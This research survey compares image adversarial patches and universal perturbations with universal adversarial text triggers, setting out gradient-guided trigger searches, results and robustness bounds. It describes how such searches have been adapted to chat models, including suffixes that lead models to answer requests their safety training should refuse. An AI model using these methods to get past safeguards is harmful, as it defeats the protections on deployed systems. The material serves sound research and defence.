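# Adversarial Patches and Universal Perturbations as Models for Inserted Text Attacks

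## Two image attacks and their text counterpart

Adversarial patches and universal perturbations both make an image-recognition model give wrong answers. A patch is a small, plainly visible area of chosen pixels, which an attacker can print and leave in view of a camera. A universal perturbation is a faint pattern of noise over the whole picture. In both cases, the attacker prepares a single pattern in advance that misleads the model on most pictures, including ones the attacker has never seen. Language models have a similar weakness. A short fixed string, often gibberish to a human reader, can mislead a model when someone adds it to almost any text. Work on the image attacks started earlier and could serve as a guide to the text attack, but its usefulness depends on how similar the attacks are, and they are less similar than their names suggest.

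### What an attacker can change

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies making one as evasion, an attack on a finished model rather than on its training. Researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against simple spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks. The usual methods compute a new alteration for each input, which *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) calls per-instance generation.

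An attacker's options depend on the form of the model's input. A digital image is a grid of pixels, each represented by a few numbers giving the strength of its colours, and an attacker can change those numbers slightly. A language model reads tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't change one by an arbitrarily small amount. The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and embeddings can be near or far from one another. But the vocabulary occupies only isolated points in that space, and an attacker who can only submit text has to choose from those points.

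The perturbation set is the set of all changes the attacker can make, such as every noise pattern below a certain strength or every string of up to ten tokens. Any claim that a model is robust is relative to a perturbation set, because a model can be very robust to one set and highly vulnerable to another.

### The three attacks defined

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single faint pattern could change a classifier's answer on most natural images. Write the image as a list of numbers x and the pattern as a list d of the same length. The attacked image is then

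x + d, where |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i.

This is a universal adversarial perturbation, or UAP. The limit ε keeps the pattern hard to see. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists 10/255 as a popular choice for pixel values between 0 and 1, so no value changes by more than about 4% of its range.

A "universal" perturbation only has to change the label on a large share of images, and the attacker sets that share. Across six networks, the patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed under this kind of limit changed the label on 78% to 94% of images not used in the computation. This figure, the fooling ratio, compares the model's answers before and after the attack, not with the correct answers, so a wrong answer that becomes right counts as a success. The same paper calls its patterns "doubly universal" because many of them also worked on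 networks other than the one they were computed on. That second property is better treated separately and called transfer.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on faintness altogether. Let m be a mask, a grid with 1 at the pixels the patch covers and 0 everywhere else, and let p hold the patch's own pixels. The attacked image is

(1 − m) × x + m × p,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the picture stays as it was. Inside it, the attacker chooses everything. Brown and colleagues shifted, rotated and rescaled the patch at random while they optimised it, so that the finished version would work in many positions and against any background. With their printed sticker lying next to a banana, a classifier that had reported "banana" with 97% confidence reported "toaster" with 99%. They also made disguised patches, which had to stay close to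 a chosen picture such as a tie-dye pattern. That is a size limit of a sort, but it measures distance from the attacker's own design and not from the scene behind the patch.

The text version arrived in 2019 from two groups working at the same time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a fixed sequence of tokens t that pushes a model towards a chosen answer when it stands before or after any input x. The attacked text is

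[t; x], where t has at most k tokens

and the semicolon means that one sequence follows the other. Their trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", placed in front of positive film reviews, cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86% to 29%. Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, used a slightly more general form in which the sequence may go in after any token of the original. The second name on that paper is also the first name on the UAP paper, so the line of descent is direct.

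*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu et al., 2020) later narrowed the perturbation set to strings that read like ordinary English, such as "combined energy efficiency", which made the attack somewhat weaker. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) applied the idea to chat models. Its attack adds a fixed suffix after the user's request, which leads the model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

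| | UAP | Adversarial patch | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same change for every input? | Yes | Yes, in the universal version | Yes |
| Limit on the size of each change? | Yes, ε at every pixel | No | No |
| Where is the change? | Spread over the whole image | In one region | In one run of tokens |
| What happens to the original content? | It stays visible under the noise | The patch overwrites part of it | All of it stays, and the text grows longer |

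The UAP and the trigger agree only in the first row. Wallace and colleagues describe triggers as a new form of universal adversarial perturbation, and they are right as far as universality goes. But a standard UAP is defined by its size limit, and a trigger has no such limit. The closest equivalent is k, which caps the number of tokens without restricting which tokens are used, much as the area of a patch limits its size but not its content. A trigger is more like a patch than like a UAP, because the attacker can choose the content freely but must keep it in one place. An argument that needs ε to be small therefore does not apply to triggers as it stands.

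The UAP has a text counterpart, but it is a vector rather than a string. Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, computed one small vector and added it to the embedding of every token. Images for a given classifier all have the same size, so one pattern fits them all, but texts vary in length. Gao and Oates therefore defined universality as using the same vector for every token, which means the total change grows with the length of the text. At the largest size they tried, the vector reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 93% to 59%, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Language models are therefore also vulnerable to faint universal noise, but someone who can only type cannot add it, because the shifted embeddings no longer correspond to any token.

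### Overwriting and inserting

The last row of the table shows how patches and triggers differ. "Adding" a UAP to an image means adding numbers to its pixel values, which leaves its size unchanged, while "adding" a trigger to a text makes the text longer. A patch is not added in either sense, because it replaces existing pixels.

A patch can therefore do harm in two ways, by drawing the model's attention and by hiding something the model needs. If the patch covers the banana, no model can find the banana, however robust it is. But hiding does not explain the result of Brown and colleagues, because a picture of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, produced the answer "toaster" much less often than the patch did.

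Inserting a trigger leaves every token of the original text in its original order, although an inserted "not" can change the right answer. A defender who knew exactly where the trigger was could delete it and recover the original text word for word, whereas removing a patch from an image would still leave the pixels it covered missing. However, a trigger shifts every token after it, and the defender does not know how long the original text was. A patch changes neither the image's dimensions nor the position of any pixel outside it.

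An attacker can also swap or delete words in a text, and many attacks on single inputs do. Gao and Oates applied swaps universally by turning their vector into a fixed table that pairs each vocabulary word with a neighbour, then using it to swap one word per sentence. The same table served every sentence, though the words swapped differed. Song and colleagues' claim that word replacement is not applicable to universal attacks, presumably because no particular word appears in every input, is therefore a little too strong. But some of the swaps were clumsy. In a task where the model had to judge whether sentences were grammatical, "the bears sniffed" became "a bears sniffed", so the model may have been right to change its answer. Insertion is an easier way to make a single edit that fits every text, and it is possible because texts have no fixed length. The size limit is missing for a different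 reason, which is that tokens are discrete.

### One change for all inputs, or one for each

A universal attack is easier to carry out in practice than one tailored to each input, because the attacker doesn't need to see the input first or compute anything on the spot. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) gives the example of a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens, which in effect adds the same perturbation to every image the camera takes. Wallace and colleagues point out that anyone can use a trigger once its inventor has published it.

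The price of this convenience is that a universal attack can never do more damage than the best attacks chosen input by input from the same perturbation set. Let L(x, s) be the damage that change s does to input x, for instance 1 if the model then answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. Then

max over s of [average over x of L(x, s)] ≤ average over x of [max over s of L(x, s)].

The left side of the inequality describes the universal attacker, who picks one s and then uses it on every input. The right side describes the tailoring attacker, who sees each input and picks the most damaging s for it. To prove the inequality, let s\* be the most damaging universal change. The tailoring attacker could also use s\* on every input, and would switch only where another change did more damage. The tailored attack therefore does at least as much damage as s\* on each input, and therefore also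 on average.

The gap between the two sides can be large. Suppose the set contains only two changes, one that fools the model on six of ten images and another that fools it on the remaining four. An attacker who tailors the change to each image succeeds on all ten, while a universal attacker, who must use the same change on every image, succeeds on at most six.

Mummadi and colleagues state the result for noise added to images, but nothing in the proof depends on addition, so it holds for patches and triggers too. They also show that the universal attacker does at least as much damage as no attack, because the set of allowed perturbations includes changing nothing. This second result holds for triggers of up to k tokens, since the empty string is one of them. It does not automatically hold for patches, because a patch of fixed size always covers something, and no single patch can reproduce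 the covered pixels of every image.

The inequality is useful to defenders. If a proof shows that, for 70% of test inputs, no change in the set can make the model's answer wrong, then no universal attack from that set can push accuracy on the test inputs below 70%. The guarantee covers only changes in the set, so one proven for faint noise does not cover a sticker. Brown and colleagues warned that defences built for small perturbations might fail against large ones like theirs.

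The guarantee is also stricter than it needs to be. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, call per-input certificates overly conservative for universal attacks because the certificates ignore the requirement that all inputs share one perturbation. In the ten-image case, per-input certificates could guarantee no correct answers, even though the model would keep four under any universal attack. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, add that models trained to meet the per-input standard lose accuracy on ordinary inputs, which is a real drawback for anyone who expects only universal attacks.

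Two constructions fall between the tailored and universal attacks, and both give a bound on universal attacks that can be much tighter than the per-input bound. Mummadi and colleagues divide the inputs into groups and let the attacker choose one change per group. Groups of one give the tailored attack, and each doubling of the group size can only reduce the damage, which never falls below what the universal attacker achieves. Xu and Singh instead discard any perturbation that fools fewer than some minimum number of inputs.

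The inequality does not hold in reverse, and success on one input is poor evidence of success on others. In *Semantic-guided Prompt Organization for Universal Goal Hijacking against LLMs*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) optimised a suffix on a single user prompt to make a chat model give a reply chosen by the attacker, then tested it on 1,000 prompts. The average success rate over fifty repetitions was 0.6%. Those suffixes were not meant to be universal, so the figure does not measure how well a universal search would do, but it does show that suffixes rarely become universal without being optimised for it.

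### Triggers and backdoors

The word "trigger" has a different meaning in backdoor attacks, where it refers to a pattern the attacker chooses, such as an odd phrase or a yellow square. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns to react to that pattern. To find the triggers of Wallace and colleagues, the attacker instead searches for a string to which an already trained model reacts badly, without tampering with its training data. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

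The distinction matters for prevention, because careful vetting of the training data can keep out a backdoor but can't protect against a weakness that nobody planted. It matters much less once the model is finished, because in both cases a fixed pattern makes the model answer wrongly on most inputs. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat both as universal perturbations and certify models against them with a single method, provided the planted pattern is small enough to fall within the perturbation set. Similarly, for text, a proof that covered every inserted string of up to k tokens would also cover a planted phrase of that length.

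## Finding one attack that works on many inputs

To find a universal attack, an attacker starts with a blank or neutral pattern, applies it to a sample of ordinary inputs, and changes it a little at a time until it misleads the model on enough of them. The finished pattern may not work on other inputs, so researchers normally report how it performs on inputs not used in the search.

The attacker also needs to know which changes help. A classifier gives every possible label a probability, and its loss for a label is a number that falls as that probability rises. An attacker who wants any wrong answer raises the loss for the correct label, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for one particular wrong label. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each number in the input rose slightly. Computing the whole gradient takes one forward run and one backward run of the model, and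 requires the model's internal parameters. The original searches for perturbations, patches and triggers all relied on this "white-box" access.

### Universal perturbations, built image by image

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues began with an empty pattern, d = 0, and took their sample images one at a time. For each image x, the procedure was:

1. Add the current pattern to x. If the model's label has already changed, go on to the next image.
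2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push r that makes the model give x + d + r a different label.
3. Add r to the pattern.
4. If the new pattern breaks the size limit, replace it with the nearest pattern that respects the limit. This step is called projection.

When the limit applies to each pixel separately, projection means clipping each entry of the pattern to the limit. If the limit is 10 and an entry is 8, a push of 5 would raise it to 13, and clipping returns it to 10. Clipping can undo part of the push's effect, and a push that works for one image can stop the pattern from working on an earlier one. The search therefore goes through the whole sample repeatedly until the pattern fools the share of images the attacker chose. Many patterns can do this, and the search doesn't look for the smallest. When the researchers shuffled the images, they got clearly different patterns for the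 same network.

The sample used to build the patterns was 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and the test used 50,000 other images. Each pixel could change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The first column below gives the share of test images whose label changed. These rates were within two percentage points of the rates on the sample, so the patterns worked about as well on new images. In a test on CaffeNet that limited the pattern's overall strength instead of the change to each pixel, the universal pattern changed about 85% of labels, while random noise of equal strength changed about 10%.

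The other columns come from *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, in which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reran the original method alongside newer ones.

| Network | Original report, 2016 | Original method, rerun | Averaged gradients, rerun | New method, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet (2016) or its near twin AlexNet (2025) | 93.3% | 84.3% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
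| VGG-F | 93.7% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 75.4% | 92.8% | 98.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 74.8% | 92.9% | 97.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 55.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 57.4% | 90.3% | 92.9% |

The "averaged gradients" method, which Zhang and colleagues credit to a 2020 paper by Shafahi and colleagues, has largely replaced the image-by-image loop. For each small batch of images, it computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to the shared pattern, moves the pattern a short way in the direction that raises the loss, and clips it. The 2025 method works the same way but also slightly varies the images and the network's parameters during the search.

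The original method scored lower in the rerun than in the 2016 report, by 24 points on GoogLeNet. The rerun may have used different trained copies of the networks, so the table may not measure progress exactly. Within the rerun, the gain from averaging is still large, and it is larger for an attacker with few images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that 500 images, fewer than one per category, were enough to fool GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. In the rerun, the original method reached 16% with 500 images and the 2025 method reached 88%. All the networks in the table date from 2015 or earlier, so even the newest results are weak evidence about the image models now in use.

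An attacker can find a pattern that fools a network on many images without using any images to make it. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) searches for a pattern that produces the strongest possible activity in a network's internal layers, on the theory that it will overwhelm whatever the picture contains. The paper reports that its patterns fooled VGG-F on 82% of images, GoogLeNet on 56% and VGG-16 on 47%. The 2016 patterns, which were made using images, did better on all three networks.

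### Patches, averaged over places and angles

A patch has to work on many images and also wherever it happens to land. Brown and colleagues put both requirements into a single average. Write A(p, x, l, t) for the image x after someone has pasted the patch p at location l, with a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of scale. The search looks for the patch that maximises

average over x, l and t of log P(target label | A(p, x, l, t)).

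Computing this average over every image and every position is infeasible, so the search estimates it from random samples. Each step pastes the current patch into some random images at random places, sizes and angles, computes the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels, and moves those pixels slightly in the direction that makes the target label more probable. A change that helps in one position but hurts in most others tends to cancel out over many steps.

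The logarithm matters here because it penalises failures heavily. A patch that gives the target label a probability of 0.9 on half the images and 0.001 on the other half has a higher average probability than one that gives 0.4 on all of them (0.45 against 0.4). But its average logarithm is about −3.5, against −0.9 for the second, so the search selects the second patch, which works moderately well on every image.

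Brown and colleagues tested each patch size on 400 random images, placing the patch at a random location. They optimised some patches on five networks together, and others on four networks before testing them on the fifth. *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając and colleagues, 2018) summarises the resulting curves as showing that a patch had to cover at least 10% of the pixels to produce the target label 90% of the time. In an image 224 pixels wide and high, that is a square about 71 pixels wide. The same paper also cites LaVAN, a rival patch attack from 2018, which covered about 2% of the image and had a 74% success rate. The test conditions differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

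Żołna and colleagues attacked with a thin frame around the picture, which, like a text trigger, adds to the input without overwriting any of it. A frame one pixel wide, less than 2% of the image, cut a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 11%. At two pixels accuracy was 0.4%, and at four it was 0.1%. A frame of random noise never took accuracy below 67%. An attack of this kind therefore doesn't need to hide part of the picture. Some of the frame's advantage over the patch probably comes from its fixed position and size, since its search didn't have to average over positions and angles as the patch search did.

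Recent tests of patches mostly reuse old ones. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) introduced a set of ready-made patches, optimised on several networks at once using Brown and colleagues' method. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) pasted one of these patches at random places in images that four ordinary classifiers had classified correctly. When the patch covered 5% of the image, it caused wrong answers on 37% to 57% of images, depending on the classifier. When it covered about 1.25%, it caused wrong answers on 19% to 35% of images across three of the classifiers. These rates count any wrong answer, even when the patch simply covered the object, so they are not comparable with the 90% figure for Brown and colleagues' patches, which counts only the target label.

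Kimhi and colleagues also tested patches at thousands of positions in each image. The larger patch misled a ResNet-50 only 39% of the time at a random position, but 84% of images had at least one position where it succeeded. An attacker who chooses the most effective position for each image is not making a fully universal attack, because only the patch's content stays fixed. The difference between 39% and 84% is therefore one measurement of the gap between universal and tailored attacks.

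It is less clear whether these patches threaten newer networks. Vision transformers cut an image into small squares and process them much as a language model processes tokens. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that patches from the ready-made set lowered the accuracy of one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, only from 85% to 83%, but lowered that of SqueezeNet, a small older network, from 67% to 10%. Nobody had optimised these patches against ViT-B/16, so the result measures transfer and doesn't show that transformers resist patches in general. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found success rates between 40% and more than 99% on different vision transformers, with the lowest rate on a model pre-trained on a larger image collection.

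### Triggers, chosen from a fixed vocabulary

The searches for perturbations and patches rely on small steps because the gradient describes the loss accurately only close to the current point. An attacker can change pixels slightly and then compute a new gradient, but can't do this with tokens, because swapping one for another may move the embedding a long way.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient anyway, by letting it rank the possible replacements instead of stepping along it. If e is the embedding of the current token, e′ that of a possible replacement and g the gradient of the loss at e, then

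estimated change in loss = (e′ − e) · g,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This is a first-order estimate, which treats the loss as if it sloped at the same rate all the way from e to e′.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that read news stories character by character. A story of 200 characters in an alphabet of 70 allows 13,800 single-character swaps, and testing them all would take 13,800 runs of the model. HotFlip ranks them after one forward and one backward run. The attack chose swaps separately for each story and succeeded on 98% of the stories. When the researchers swapped whole words and allowed only near-synonyms that kept the sentence's meaning, they could change the label on only 2% of the film reviews that their classifier had labelled correctly.

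Wallace and colleagues turned this into a universal search. They averaged the gradient over a batch of texts and put no requirement on what the inserted words meant, apart from a ban on sentiment words in the film-review test. The search goes as follows:

1. Fill the trigger with a neutral word, such as "the" repeated three times, and place it in front of every text in the batch.
2. Compute the average gradient of the target label's loss at each position in the trigger.
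3. For one position, estimate the change in loss for every word in the vocabulary, and keep a shortlist of those with the lowest estimates. For film reviews the shortlist had 20 words.
4. Run the real model on the batch with each shortlisted word in place, and keep the word that gives the lowest actual loss.
5. Do the same for the next position, then repeat the whole process with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

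A small example shows why step 4 is necessary. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current token sits at (0, 0), and the gradient there is (1, −2). The attacker wants the loss to fall. There are three candidate tokens, A at (−1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (−2, −1). Since the current embedding is (0, 0), the estimate for each is just its embedding multiplied by the gradient:

- A: (−1 × 1) + (0 × −2) = −1
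- B: (0 × 1) + (1 × −2) = −2
- C: (−2 × 1) + (−1 × −2) = 0

B has the lowest estimated loss. Suppose that the true loss at a point (a, b) is 5 + a − 2b + 3b². Its gradient at (0, 0) is indeed (1, −2), but the last term makes the loss curve upwards as b moves away from zero. The loss is 5 at the current token and 4 at A, exactly as estimated. At B it is 6, so the swap with the best estimate leaves the attacker worse off. At C it is 8. By running the model on all three candidates, the attacker would find that A is the best choice.

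If the two numbers were pixel values, the attacker could move b from 0 to 0.1. The estimated change for that step is −0.2 and the true change is −0.17, so the gradient would be a good guide. The only problem with B is that it lies too far in a direction where small steps help.

Another method is to take the small step anyway and then round to the nearest token. Behjati and colleagues used a similar method. In the example, a step of one tenth of the gradient leads to (−0.1, 0.2). The nearest token is still the one at (0, 0), so the search ends where it began. Wallace and colleagues tried this and found that it made slower progress than ranking.

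*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which mainly sought triggers that read more naturally, compared the search methods on film reviews. Without a trigger, the classifier got 91% of positive reviews right. Ranking candidates by gradient and then re-scoring them lowered that to 8.6%, while stepping and rounding lowered it only to 68%. Drawing candidates at random and re-scoring them with the real model worked almost as well as the gradient search, lowering accuracy to 11.3%. The gradient helped more on negative reviews, where accuracy was 9.3% with the gradient search and 20.3% with random candidates.

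Re-scoring seems to account for most of the attack's effect, at least on positive reviews. But this was an easy test for a random search, because Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed sentiment words, and a vocabulary taken from film reviews is full of them. Repeating one plainly negative word three times, with no search, lowered accuracy to 38%. A random search would probably do worse where useful words are rarer.

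### How well the triggers worked

Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on one part of each dataset and tested them on another. Apart from film reviews, their main classification task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They added one word to the second sentence. The inference rows below give the range over three models and five trigger words.

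| Task and correct label | Trigger length | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive | 1 word | 86% | 46% |
| Film reviews, positive | 3 words | 86% | 29% |
| Film reviews, positive | 10 words | 86% | 13% |
| Film reviews, negative | 3 words | 87% | 24% |
| Inference, entailment | 1 word | 89–91% | 0–2% |
| Inference, neutral | 1 word | 80–85% | 1–29% |
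| Inference, contradiction | 1 word | 85–86% | 61–80% |

Longer triggers reduced accuracy more, but the task mattered at least as much as the length. One word was enough to destroy a model's ability to recognise entailment, while ten words still left 13% of positive reviews correctly classified. The contradiction row shows that a universal attack can work very well on one class and poorly on another in the same model.

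The same search also worked on a model that answers questions by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. The researchers put a false answer inside the trigger and optimised the words around it. Depending on the type of question, the model gave exactly that false answer 32% to 48% of the time. With the false answer alone, the rate was between 1% and 29%, so much of the effect came from the optimised words.

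Most of these models predate the transformer, the design behind current language models. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) repeated the film-review attack on DistilBERT, a small transformer. A five-token trigger cut accuracy from 89.2% to 2.4% on positive reviews and from 92.4% to 10% on negative ones. A ten-token trigger cut it to 0.4% and 1.6%. The newer design gave no protection in this test, although DistilBERT is tiny by present standards. Researchers have also used the search against more practical targets, such as the classifier of unfair terms in online contracts described in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022).

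Some later results look even stronger. A universal attack can't do more damage than the best tailored attacks from the same perturbation set, but one of these results seems at first to break that rule. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020), two-token triggers cut a classifier's accuracy on two collections of film reviews to between 0.2% and 2.8%. Three attacks that changed up to two words in each review, tailoring the changes to that review, left accuracy between 26% and 92%.

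The rule still holds because the perturbation sets were different. The tailored attacks had to keep the review's meaning close to the original, as judged by a separate language model, while the triggers did not have to. When Le and colleagues discarded attacked reviews that failed such a similarity check, accuracy under the triggers rose to between 28% and 30%, and the best tailored attack did slightly more damage than the triggers in one of the four tests. The rule also concerns the most damaging change that exists for each input, which a practical search may fail to find.

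The size of a reported drop therefore depends a good deal on which words the attacker may use. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) reports that a three-word trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, while Wallace and colleagues' trigger of the same length cut it to 29%. Singla and colleagues say they excluded sentiment words, but their published triggers contain some openly positive and negative words, which may explain much of the difference.

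Singla and colleagues give good evidence that a trigger search needs no real texts. They used the gradient to compose about 300 artificial "reviews" that the model rated as strongly positive or negative, then ran the usual trigger search on those. The resulting trigger did exactly as much damage to positive reviews as one found with real data, and on negative reviews the two differed by only 0.2 points. By contrast, the image patterns that *Fast Feature Fool* computed without data were much less effective than those computed from photographs. This difference doesn't show that text is easier to attack without data, because *Fast Feature Fool* made no artificial images to use in place of real ones.

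Other researchers have since adapted the token search to chat models. In this version, the loss measures how far the model is from complying with a request that its safety training should make it refuse.

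## How much control pixels and tokens give an attacker

Tokens are discrete, which makes searching for a trigger harder than searching for a patch. This could mean that text models are safer, or only that their weak points are harder to find. A better search won't help an attacker if no string of twenty tokens can make the model do what they want, but if such strings exist and current searches miss them, the model is protected only until someone improves the search.

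### Counting the attacker's options

One rough measure of an attacker's power is the number of different attacks available, counted in bits. One bit is a choice between two options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of an image 224 pixels wide and high. Each pixel has three colour values of 8 bits each, so the patch holds

50 × 50 × 3 × 8 = 60,000 bits.

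A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so a trigger of 20 tokens holds about 312 bits. The patch holds nearly 200 times as many. A universal perturbation is faint but holds even more. If it can change each of the image's 150,528 colour values by up to 10 steps in either direction, it has 21 options per value, or about 660,000 bits.

Each token holds so few bits because tokens are discrete, but the total is also low because triggers are usually short. A text of about 3,800 tokens holds as many bits as the patch, and an attacker who controls a whole web page may be able to insert a text that long.

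Even 312 bits allow about 10⁹⁴ different strings, while an attacker needs to fix only one bit of output to change the answer of a classifier with two labels. The number of strings therefore can't show whether any of the available attacks works. That also depends on how many bits of input an attacker must control to fix one bit of output.

### Fort's scaling law

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) tests the hypothesis that models are vulnerable when the attacker controls many more input dimensions than the output has. An image classifier, for example, may take in 150,528 numbers and choose among 1,000 labels, which is only about 10 bits of output. Fort argues that with so many ways to change an image and so few labels, almost any image lies close to a region that the model assigns to some other label. With language models, a researcher can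 vary the number of input and output dimensions by attacking more or fewer tokens and demanding a longer or shorter output.

The main experiments changed embeddings, not tokens. Fort took a random text, added a vector of any size to the embedding of each of its first a tokens, and used the gradient to adjust those vectors until the model continued the text with t chosen tokens. The target tokens were random, so the model's knowledge of ordinary language was no help in producing them. For each a, Fort estimated t_max, the target length at which the success rate fell to one half, and found that

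t_max = κ × a.

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate by controlling one token's embedding. It was about 24 in Pythia-70M, a research model with 70 million parameters, and about 128 in the 1.4-billion-parameter version. In the smaller model, κ stayed the same with up to 100 unrelated tokens between the attack and the output, but fell to about 8 with 2,000.

Control shrank in proportion when Fort let the attacker change only some of the numbers in each embedding. It also shrank by a factor of n when a single perturbation had to make n texts continue in n different ways. Each text had its own random target, so the amount of output the perturbation had to determine grew with n. A universal attack usually aims for the same result on every input, so the law doesn't imply that a trigger must get longer to work on more texts.

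To compare models, Fort converted κ into an "attack resistance" χ, the number of input bits needed to control one output bit:

χ = (d × p) / (κ × log₂ V),

where d is the number of entries in an embedding, p the number of bits in each entry and V the size of the vocabulary. For Pythia-70M, one embedding holds 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits and fixes 24.2 × 15.6 ≈ 378 bits of output, so χ is about 22. Across five Pythia models, the largest with 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, χ ranged from about 15 to 25.

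Fort calls this surprisingly constant, which is fair within the Pythia family. But Microsoft's Phi-1 has embeddings the same size as Pythia-1.4B's and a χ of 49, three times as high. The figures also assume that the model uses all 16 bits of every entry, which Fort thinks is unlikely.

Fort then attacked Pythia-70M by swapping tokens. The search tried every token in the vocabulary at one position, kept the best, and moved to the next position without revisiting earlier ones. It took about 12 swapped tokens to control one output token, and 33 to control four. Overall, Fort estimates that an attacker needs about 8 input tokens per output token when swapping tokens, compared with 1/24 of one token's embedding when changing embeddings directly.

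| Pythia-70M | Swapping tokens | Changing embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Bits the attacker controls per token attacked | 15.6 | 8,192 |
| Output tokens fixed per token attacked | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| Input bits needed per output bit (χ) | 8.3 | 21.7 |

Changing embeddings instead of tokens gave the attacker about 500 times as many bits but only about 200 times as much control. The token attack gave 2.6 times as much control per bit, although Fort writes in the introduction that the two are within a factor of two. Fort finds a token advantage plausible because models learn to process tokens, not arbitrary vectors. On this account, discreteness protects text models by leaving the attacker far fewer bits to change.

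The weak point of the comparison is the figure of 8 tokens, which comes from a crude search on one tiny model. A better search might need fewer. An attacker who controls *a* tokens in a fixed text can submit at most *Vᵃ* different inputs, where *V* is the vocabulary size, and each input produces one output if the model always picks its most probable next token. There are *Vᵗ* possible targets of *t* tokens, so the attacker can't reach all of them unless *a* is at least *t*. For arbitrary targets, the true number of input tokens needed per output token in Fort's experiment must therefore lie between 1 and about 8.

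### Later tests of the law

Work on tokens suggests that an attacker can sometimes control a model's output with close to the minimum number of input tokens. *Claudini* (2026) describes attempts to make models of about 7 billion parameters produce a target of 10 random tokens by choosing 15 input tokens, or 1.5 input tokens per output token. Suitable inputs exist because a prompt can ask the model to repeat the target. However, the model must understand the instruction, and Pythia-70M may be too weak to do so.

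Controlling a single output token can also take only a few input tokens. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) reports that 10 or fewer chosen tokens could make the true next token of a Wikipedia text the model's top prediction more than 97% of the time. This is an easier test than Fort's, because the true next token is often a likely one anyway. But 4 or fewer tokens were also enough to make some of the least likely tokens the top prediction.

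For embeddings, the linear law has held up better than the constant. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, optimised vectors to make a model reproduce a given text. The length of text they could store grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, though growth fell somewhat short of linear in Llama-3.2-1B. With one vector and random words, Pythia-1.4B reproduced 139 tokens, close to Fort's estimate of 128 for that model. Llama-3.2-1B, whose embeddings are the same size, reproduced 316, which gives a χ of about 6 in Fort's formula, well below the Pythia range. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that newer models make better use of their embeddings because of better pre-training. If so, better training may give more control to an attacker with access to the embeddings.

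These results count a text as reproduced if the model gets 99% of its tokens right when the researchers supply the correct preceding tokens at every step, which an attacker can't do. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let models generate on their own from vectors that had reached about 99% accuracy, and accuracy fell below 1%. The few original errors were nearly always in the first or second token, and everything after them went wrong. A stricter method that added target tokens one by one still reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens exactly from one vector in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the 1,568 in the earlier paper's title. One vector can therefore encode a long text exactly, but near-perfect accuracy measured with the correct preceding tokens supplied can be useless to an attacker who needs exact text.

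Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also tested Fort's broader hypothesis on small images, each made of 3,072 numbers. The images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to one class varied in about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of that class varied in about 10 on the same measure. Across 18 networks, those whose classes varied in fewer dimensions were more robust. This supports the idea that excess input dimensions cause vulnerability, but it is only a correlation, and the comparison didn't vary the size of the output, the other half of Fort's ratio.

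### Pixels and tokens in the same model

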